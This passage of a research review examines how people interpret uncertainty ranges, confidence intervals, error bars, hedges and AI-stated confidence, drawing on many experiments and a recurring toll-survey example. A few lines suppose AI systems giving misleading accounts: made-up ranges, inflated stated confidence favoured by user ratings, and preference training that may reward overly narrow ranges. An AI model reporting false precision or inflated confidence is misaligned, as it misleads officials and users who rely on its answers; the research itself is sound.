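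The results for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths support the same conclusion. Some of Kerr and colleagues' participants read about deaths in the past week, while others read a forecast. When ranges were shown, the past week's was 439 to 698, and the forecast's was nearly three times as wide. On the seven-point scale, participants rated the forecast 0.24 points more uncertain than the past week's figure when they saw the ranges, and 0.27 points more when they didn't. People evidently expected a forecast to be less certain, and seeing the wider range didn't increase the difference.

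People do sometimes pay attention to the width of a range. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which participants relied more on other people's estimates, such as the number of calories in a food, when these were narrow ranges rather than wide ranges or single numbers. This may be because most people have some idea of how many calories a food might contain, so they can tell whether a range rules out many plausible values.

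For the toll, the obvious comparison is with 50%. A council paper could report "between 45% and 57%, so a majority may be against it", which gives readers both the range and what it implies. This wording seems likely to help, although none of these experiments tested it.

### The preference for narrow ranges

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes a study in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The researchers told them that the true number was 159 and asked which estimate was better. About 90% chose 140–150, although only 50–300 contained the answer.

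Yaniv and Foster argue that this is a sensible trade-off, because people want an estimate to be informative as well as accurate, and "50–300" is barely informative. In their earlier model, from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the reader judges a miss relative to the precision claimed, dividing the distance from the middle of the range to the truth by the range's width. The ranges "120–140" and "130–132" have nearly the same midpoint, but the first is off by about 1.5 times its width and the second by 14 times, so the second seems much worse. A range that narrowly misses the truth can therefore lose a little credit for the error and still be preferred to a much wider one because it is more informative.

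The interval score, which adds a range's width to a charge for missing the truth, gives a way to check whether the preference is reasonable. The range 140–150 is 10 wide and misses by 9. The range 50–300 is 250 wide and doesn't miss. The charge for missing depends on the nominal level, so the scores do too (lower is better):

| Nominal level | Score of 140–150 | Score of 50–300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 + 4 × 9 = 46 | 250 |
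| 80% | 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 | 250 |
| 90% | 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 | 250 |
| 95% | 10 + 40 × 9 = 370 | 250 |

The narrow range is better below a nominal level of 92.5%, and the wide range is better above it. So people who took the two ranges as ordinary guesses were right to prefer the narrow one, and would have been right even if both had been presented as 90% intervals. The narrow range's midpoint is also slightly closer to the truth, 14 away instead of 16. But if both are taken as 95% intervals, the wide range is better, because a 95% interval is supposed to miss only one time in twenty.

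The trade-off is a good reason to prefer informative guesses, but it doesn't justify labelling them "95%". A forecaster can instead give a 50% range, which is only about a third as wide as a 95% range if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. An estimate of 55%, plus or minus 8 points at the 95% level, would become plus or minus about 2.8 points at the 50% level. Both ranges would be accurately labelled, and printing them together would show the reader how much wider the range has to be for the extra confidence.

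The study also made the choice easier than it usually is, because participants knew the answer. An official comparing ranges from two AI systems before the vote can tell only which is narrower. Yaniv and Foster point out that forecasters get immediate credit for being informative but get credit for accuracy only after somebody checks. A vendor whose system gives narrow ranges could benefit in the same way, especially if nobody checks them later. If people also prefer narrow ranges when they rate chatbot responses, preference training could teach models to give them, though this is conjecture.

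Even when people's ranges miss too often, their widths may be informative. In their 1997 experiments, Yaniv and Foster found that the typical error was between 0.7 and 1.1 times the width of the range, depending on how they asked for the range. People also tended to give wider ranges on questions where they made larger errors, with average correlations of 0.71 to 0.82. Some of that correlation probably reflects units, since a guess about a mountain's height in feet will have both a larger error and a wider range than a guess about a date. Still, a listener who takes a friend's "ten years either way" as a rough guide to the likely error will often be about right. That habit is riskier with language models, since Renda and colleagues found wider distributions reliably went with larger errors on only one of their three subjects.

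### What people think a 95% interval means

Training in statistics doesn't guarantee that someone will read a confidence interval correctly. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, described to 120 psychology researchers and 476 students a professor who reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average. The participants marked six statements about the interval as true or false. All six were false, in the sense that they did not follow from the professor's result.

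The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, compared with 3.51 for first-year students who had never taken a course in statistical inference. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six 1.6% of the time. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced did no better than the others.

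The test was harsh, because people who didn't know an answer had no way to say so and none of the statements was true. The most familiar mistake, which 59% of the researchers made, was to agree that the true average had a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. This mistake is often harmless because, as the toll example showed, it can give practically the right answer when the sample is large and the assumptions hold.

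But this mistake can't account for all the answers. If an average has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95% probability of being above zero. Only 38% of the researchers accepted that second statement, so at least a fifth of them accepted the first but not the second, which follows from it. Those researchers do not seem to have had a consistent interpretation, even a wrong one. Hoekstra and colleagues also cite research in which a quarter of graduate students had trouble understanding how an interval's width relates to its confidence level. Readers with the same trouble could misread a 50% range printed beside a 95% one.

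Members of the public also struggle with margins of error. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, showed people in the US and Norway a summary of a trial on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID-19, then asked which of four statements best fitted the result. Including the margin of error in the summary helped, but most people still chose the wrong statement. Between 21% and 36% chose correctly with it, depending on the country and the rest of the wording, compared with at most 4% without it.

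### Error bars on graphs

A bar on a chart adds another problem because it can show any of several quantities. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) mentions a review of papers published in the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012. The error bars showed the standard error, which measures uncertainty about an average, 49% of the time. They showed the standard deviation, which measures how much individual cases vary, 42% of the time, and in 5% the quantity was unspecified. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation is 100 times the standard error.

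Confusing a standard error with a 95% confidence interval is a smaller mistake, because the interval is only about twice as long, but it can change a conclusion. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a figure until two averages were just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many researchers did not adequately distinguish the two kinds of bar.

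Readers often judge whether two results differ by checking whether their error bars overlap, but this shortcut can mislead in either direction. Suppose a survey finds 55% support for a toll among 1,000 drivers and 50% among 1,000 cyclists. The 95% intervals overlap, running from about 52% to 58% and from 47% to 53%, but the 5-point difference is statistically significant because its margin of error is 4.4 points. If support among drivers were 54%, bars of one standard error would run from 52.4% to 55.6% and from 48.4% to 51.6%. These bars don't overlap, but the 4-point difference is within the margin of error and so is not significant.

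Readers can also mistake an error bar around an average for the spread of individual cases. Hofman and colleagues tested this with an imaginary game in which players slide a boulder across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". An ordinary boulder travels 100 metres on average, and a special one that players can rent travels 104. Individual slides vary with a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder beats an ordinary one only 57% of the time.

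Some of the participants, who were members of the public, saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the averages, which were about 1 metre either side. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for individual slides, about 30 metres either side. The differences were large:

| Chart | Estimated chance of winning | Price people would pay for the boulder |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
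| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

The last price is what the boulder is worth to someone who wants the highest average winnings. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption reduced the gap in price only to 72 against 54. In a second experiment, people who saw confidence intervals also greatly underestimated how much individual slides varied, and they hardly distinguished a small advantage from a large one. When the special boulder's true chance of winning rose from 57% to 76%, their average estimate rose by only 3 points, compared with 10 for people who saw prediction intervals. An animation of individual slides worked about as well as prediction intervals.

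The confidence intervals in this experiment were correct, and they would have been the better choice for a question about averages. If an AI system estimates that a toll would shorten the average commute by 4 minutes, plus or minus 1, that range is useful to a council interested in the total time saved. A commuter deciding whether to support the toll needs to know how much the effect varies from person to person. Someone who mistakes the range for that variation could wrongly conclude that nearly everyone will save 3 to 5 minutes.

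### What probably applies to AI results

Misreadings of intervals and graphs seem the most likely to carry over to AI-generated results, because using an AI agent doesn't teach readers what the 95% means. The agent does make clearer presentation easier, since readers can ask it to label every error bar, convert standard errors into 95% intervals, or draw a second chart of individual outcomes.

Insensitivity to width plausibly carries over to AI results as well, where it could do more harm. National statistics offices have established methods for calculating their margins, but a language model may write "plus or minus 1" without using one. A reader who pays little attention to width is unlikely to question whether the answer could be known so precisely. However, a chatbot user can ask what a range means for their decision, which the people in these experiments couldn't do.

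The findings on trust are harder to transfer to AI systems. Participants were judging the writers of official reports, civil servants, and the people behind health statistics, and many probably already had settled opinions about such sources. Readers could take a range from an unfamiliar AI system as a sign of care or as a sign that the system doesn't have the answer. The trust experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues didn't test either reaction. They also asked for ratings after a single short text, whereas an official may use the same system every week and remember its mistakes.

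Those experiments also measured trust rather than reliance. A councillor could trust "51%, plus or minus 6 points" as much as "51%" and still vote as if a majority were certain. The experiments did not ask people to tell a well-founded range from an unfounded one. They show that communicators can usually add a range without losing much trust, which is a good reason to report honest uncertainty. But a vendor could add a made-up range and lose just as little trust.

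## How an AI's stated confidence changes reliance on its answers

In several experiments, researchers showed people AI answers with a stated confidence and recorded which answers they accepted. People made better decisions in some experiments, while in others the stated confidence made no difference or did harm. The results seem to depend mostly on whether the confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and on whether people could check the answers, learn the outcome, or add knowledge the AI lacked.

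### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Making people more sceptical doesn't necessarily produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions about transport law and gets 70 right. The official accepts nine answers in ten, whether or not they are right. For the rest, the official does their own research, which gives the right answer half the time. Two kinds of warning would change the outcome like this:

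| Warning | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions the official gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 68 |
| A general warning that lowers all acceptance to 70% | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 64 |
| Hedges that lower acceptance of wrong answers to 30% | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 77 |

The general warning does harm because the official's research is less reliable than the AI's answers. The warning would help only if the research were right more than 70% of the time. The hedges on wrong answers help even if the research is poor.

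A simple way to measure the difference is to subtract the share of wrong answers that people accept from the share of right answers they accept. The result is 60 points when the hedges are on wrong answers, and zero with the general warning or no warning. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) use this measure in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* and note that a fall in overall acceptance doesn't show that people are any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

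People may also agree with an AI because they reached the same answer themselves. Some researchers therefore ask participants to answer before showing them the AI's answer, while others compare the results with those of a group that has no AI.

### When a hedge prompts people to check

In September 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Participants could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the AI's eight answers were right.

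Some people saw these answers without hedges. For others, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", or an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Got the question right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 75% | 73% |
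| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 78% | 68% |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. First-person hedges still raised users' accuracy by 9 points, partly because the AI gave poor advice. People without it got 74% of the questions right, so almost anything that made users rely on it less would have helped.

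The hedges also prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search will usually confirm a right answer and sometimes expose a wrong one, so even hedges placed at random can reduce reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. Consistent with this explanation, an exploratory analysis found that a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong.

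Over-reliance remained high. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no AI answers were right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw unhedged answers.

Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw them were more likely to attribute the uncertainty to a hard question or conflicting sources, while people who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limitations (21%, compared with 7%). First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (an average of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25), which gives vendors a commercial reason to prefer impersonal hedges even though they work less well.

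The benefit of random hedges probably depends on how inaccurate the AI was. If a system is right more often than its users, hedges that make users reject its answers at random will lower their accuracy, unless they can reliably check the answers.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. For each puzzle, people chose an answer alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the 20. In a pilot, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time.

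On eight of the puzzles, the AI's answer was either right and labeled high confidence or wrong and labeled low confidence, and its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 points. On seven others, the label was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one, and the gain was only 2 points. When people had got a puzzle wrong and the AI had it right, they mostly switched to the AI's answer if its confidence was high and mostly kept their own if it was low.

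Fregosi and colleagues call these two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but the difference is closer to one of discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), because even a well-calibrated system gets some confident answers wrong. In the favourable condition, the researchers labelled every answer correctly, which no real system could do, so the 20-point gain is probably near the most that confidence labels could achieve on these puzzles.

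People also rated the AI's advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.87 for low confidence). Whether the confidence label matched the correctness of the advice made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A vendor guided by user ratings would therefore have more reason to raise its system's stated confidence than to make that confidence accurate.

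Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of hedges that come from a model's own uncertainty. In their puzzle game, a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recorded exchanges from these games and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

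| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

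The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. With these hedges, people distinguished right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board. But the hedges relied on knowledge an AI wouldn't have, since it would avoid moves it knew were wrong.

The more realistic hedges appeared whenever the model's uncertainty passed a set level. Of these hedges, 69% were on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. When one of these hedges appeared on a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People who saw these hedges were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw only the description, although a gap of that size could be chance.

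Kim's random hedges helped, whereas these nearly random ones did not. The likely reason is that people answering the medical questions could look things up. People judging the puzzle moves could say that they would ask the AI to explain, but they were reading a recording and never got a reply. (Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim's hedges as having no effect on accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report the 9-point gain for the first-person ones.)

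The precise description expressed no uncertainty, but it helped a good deal because it let people compare the piece they had asked for with the one the AI had chosen. For the toll survey, the equivalent would be reporting that the 55% counts "probably" as a yes. An official could object to that choice straight away, but wouldn't learn of it from a confidence percentage.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports a better result for wording based on a model's own confidence. When people read three language models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers was generally less well calibrated than the model's own and distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched each explanation's wording to the model's confidence. This can work only if the model's confidence helps distinguish right answers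 from wrong ones, and GPT-4.1's barely did so on the puzzle moves. The study also measured how confident people felt, so the improvement doesn't directly show that they would make better decisions.

### Telling people that the confidence is off

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 126 people each, to test whether users notice and allow for an AI whose confidence is consistently too high. Participants had to decide whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people working alone got right 65% of the time. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

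In the first experiment, people got no help in judging the AI. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also revealed the right answer after each of ten practice photos and the AI's overall accuracy after the last one. No participants got feedback during the 30 photos that counted.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
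|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

When the AI's average confidence was only 10 points too high or too low, people lost around 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Overconfidence led them to follow more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to ignore more correct advice.

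Without help, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident. The three groups' trust ratings were about the same, so an experiment that measured only trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

With help, about three-quarters of people recognised that the AI's stated confidence didn't match its accuracy, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. They trusted its answers less, even though the AI was as accurate as before. It would have been more sensible to adjust the stated confidence, for example by subtracting 10 points when an AI states 80% and is right 70% of the time. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, which roughly offset the gain.

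The wording of the warning may be partly to blame. Its example of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as that of the AI in the experiment. Li and colleagues also gave the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show what either would do alone.

They conclude that the best solution is to give people calibrated confidence levels. An official who has seen a system's reliability diagram could in principle correct its percentages mentally, but these results suggest that many people would do it badly. It is safer for the developer, or the official's own staff, to replace the percentage with a calibrated one before anyone uses it.

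### After a confident error

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study people who learn after each answer whether the AI was right. In each of 60 rounds, a player saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence, then judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

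In ordinary rounds the AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. Every answer with a stated confidence above 55% was right, so strictly speaking the AI was underconfident, although the researchers call it calibrated. Its stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones very well. A player who accepted every answer stated at 45% or more and rejected the rest would judge about 91% of the answers correctly. Players who saw only ordinary rounds managed 89% to 92%, depending on the analysis. This shows that, with feedback, people can learn to use confidence percentages even when the numbers shouldn't be taken literally.

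Another group played ten ordinary rounds, and then the AI gave five wrong answers in a row, each with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%. The remaining 45 rounds were ordinary. These players bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 for those who saw only ordinary rounds, and after the errors they earned 4.0 cents a round instead of 5.2.

Some caution is reasonable after five confident errors in a row, because the system may have changed, but the players' caution lasted long after the AI had returned to normal. In a further experiment that varied the number of errors, players who had seen five judged 90% of the answers correctly after round 40, nearly as many as players who had seen none. They still bet less, however, at 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

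A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but nine reduced earnings over the rest of the game from 207 cents to 118. Five correct answers stated with very low confidence lowered bets less than five confident errors did, but reduced earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents a round.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a similar asymmetry in a much larger experiment. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most included a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a change of wording.

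A chatbot's stated confidence made little difference to how people rated its answer before they knew whether it was right. They rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, even though the versions that gave percentages showed 85% and 30%. When people learned that the answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.4 points on average, and it fell further if the chatbot had expressed high confidence. The kind of confidence indicator no longer mattered by then. People rated a single screenshot, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would act on the answer.

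Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err on the side of low confidence, because confident errors damage trust most. The other experiments give reason to doubt this. In the photo task, confidence that was 10 points too low reduced people's accuracy at least as much as confidence 10 points too high, and in the betting game, underconfidence and overconfidence reduced earnings by similar amounts.

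People also interpret confidence percentages differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some of whom thought confidence meant the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already checked its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". A developer could avoid some of this confusion by replacing "85% confident" with "right about 85 times in 100 on questions like this", if its records support the claim.

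### A score, a diagram or highlighted words

A long answer can contain some claims that are nearly certain and others that are guesses, and a single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which are which. One alternative is to show the uncertainty of each part. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, May 2026) reports an experiment that compared ways of doing this. The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Everyone could click on links in the answers or search the web.

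One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on the words where the model's confidence was lowest.

| Display | Gave the same answer as the AI | Got the question right | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 56% | 34% |
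| Reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 32% | 25% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 65% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% | no significant change | no significant change |

None of the displays changed accuracy significantly. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, by about the same amount whether it was right (from 83% to 89%) or wrong (from 52% to 57%), so they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the answer look reliable, although the experiment didn't test this. Highlighting also may not mark a doubtful fact, since token probabilities depend on wording too.

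The diagram of reasoning steps reduced checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without consulting other sources. One participant in this group didn't verify the answer because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". Skipping verification is risky because the scores came from the same model as the answer and may share its mistakes. A search is more likely to reveal them.

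The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the uncertainty scores. They derived the word scores from token probabilities and got the others by asking the model. The diagram format, for instance, could have discouraged checking regardless of the scores it contained.

### What the person can add

Even confidence that distinguishes well between right and wrong answers is of limited use to someone who can't improve on the doubtful ones. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

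An official can make better use of a hedge when they have information the model lacks. If a system expresses uncertainty about why the city dropped an earlier toll plan, an official who worked on the plan may know the answer, so the hedge directs them to a point they can check. If the uncertainty is about how drivers in general respond to a 10% price rise, the official probably doesn't know either, and the hedge is useful only if it leads them to consult a study or an expert.

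This is also an argument for showing the alternatives that a system rates as plausible. For questions with a fixed list of answers, conformal prediction can produce a set that contains the right answer with a stated frequency. In the photo task, a set might contain New York and Chicago but not San Francisco. Somebody who knows Chicago well could then choose between the two, whereas "New York, 60%" doesn't show which alternative to consider. A set with all three cities wouldn't rule any of them out. A person who can't tell New York from Chicago would gain little from either format.

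None of the experiments described so far put a range around a number. The nearest case is an experiment on house valuation by Prabhudesai and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues summarise. The experiment showed people an AI's uncertainty as a plot of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability, and found that this made them slow down and think more analytically.

A range on an AI's estimate can probably guide reliance under the same conditions as a percentage. The range has to be wider where the errors are larger, and people have to rely less on an estimate when its range is wider. The second condition may not hold, since people in the earlier experiments on unemployment figures hardly responded to the width of a range. Doubling the width of an AI's error bar may therefore not have the same effect as lowering its stated confidence.

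### Checking in real conversations

People in experiments know that the researchers care about right answers, and they usually have only one task. Biswas and Lin (2026) studied ordinary use in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysing 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The conversations came from two public collections and ran from 2023 to 2025. The researchers used word lists to find hedges and a language model to sort the replies by whether the user accepted the answer by carrying on, checked it by asking for a source or confirmation, or challenged it by disputing it. Users checked or challenged 29% of the answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation.

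Hedges made little difference to whether users checked or challenged an answer. After controlling for topic, length, model and other factors, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for hedged answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For example, if users checked 10 unhedged answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 hedged answers for every 70 they accepted. The pattern varied with the task. In requests for technical help, users checked hedged answers slightly more often and challenged them less often.

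In Kim's experiment, by comparison, first-person hedges raised the share of answers for which people searched the internet from 23% to 34%. The conversation records measure something different, because they don't show whether a user clicked on a source or looked something up elsewhere. Somebody who read a hedge, confirmed the answer with a web search and carried on would count as accepting it. Hedges may therefore prompt more checking than the records show.

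The comparison is also observational. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, but a chatbot may hedge more on difficult questions, which users might have doubted anyway. That would make hedges look more effective than they are. The labels are also imperfect. One human reviewer agreed with the language model on 89% of a sample of replies it had marked as checks and 92% of those it had marked as challenges, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

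The medical answers in the experiments were also easier to check than answers in the conversations, because the questions came with links and time to search. In the conversations, 32% of the answers with checkable content mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Some platforms' sources may be missing from the released records.

Users also checked answers far more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five suitable exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers. The topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation predicted the user's next move better than hedges and other features of the answer did, though neither group of factors predicted it well.
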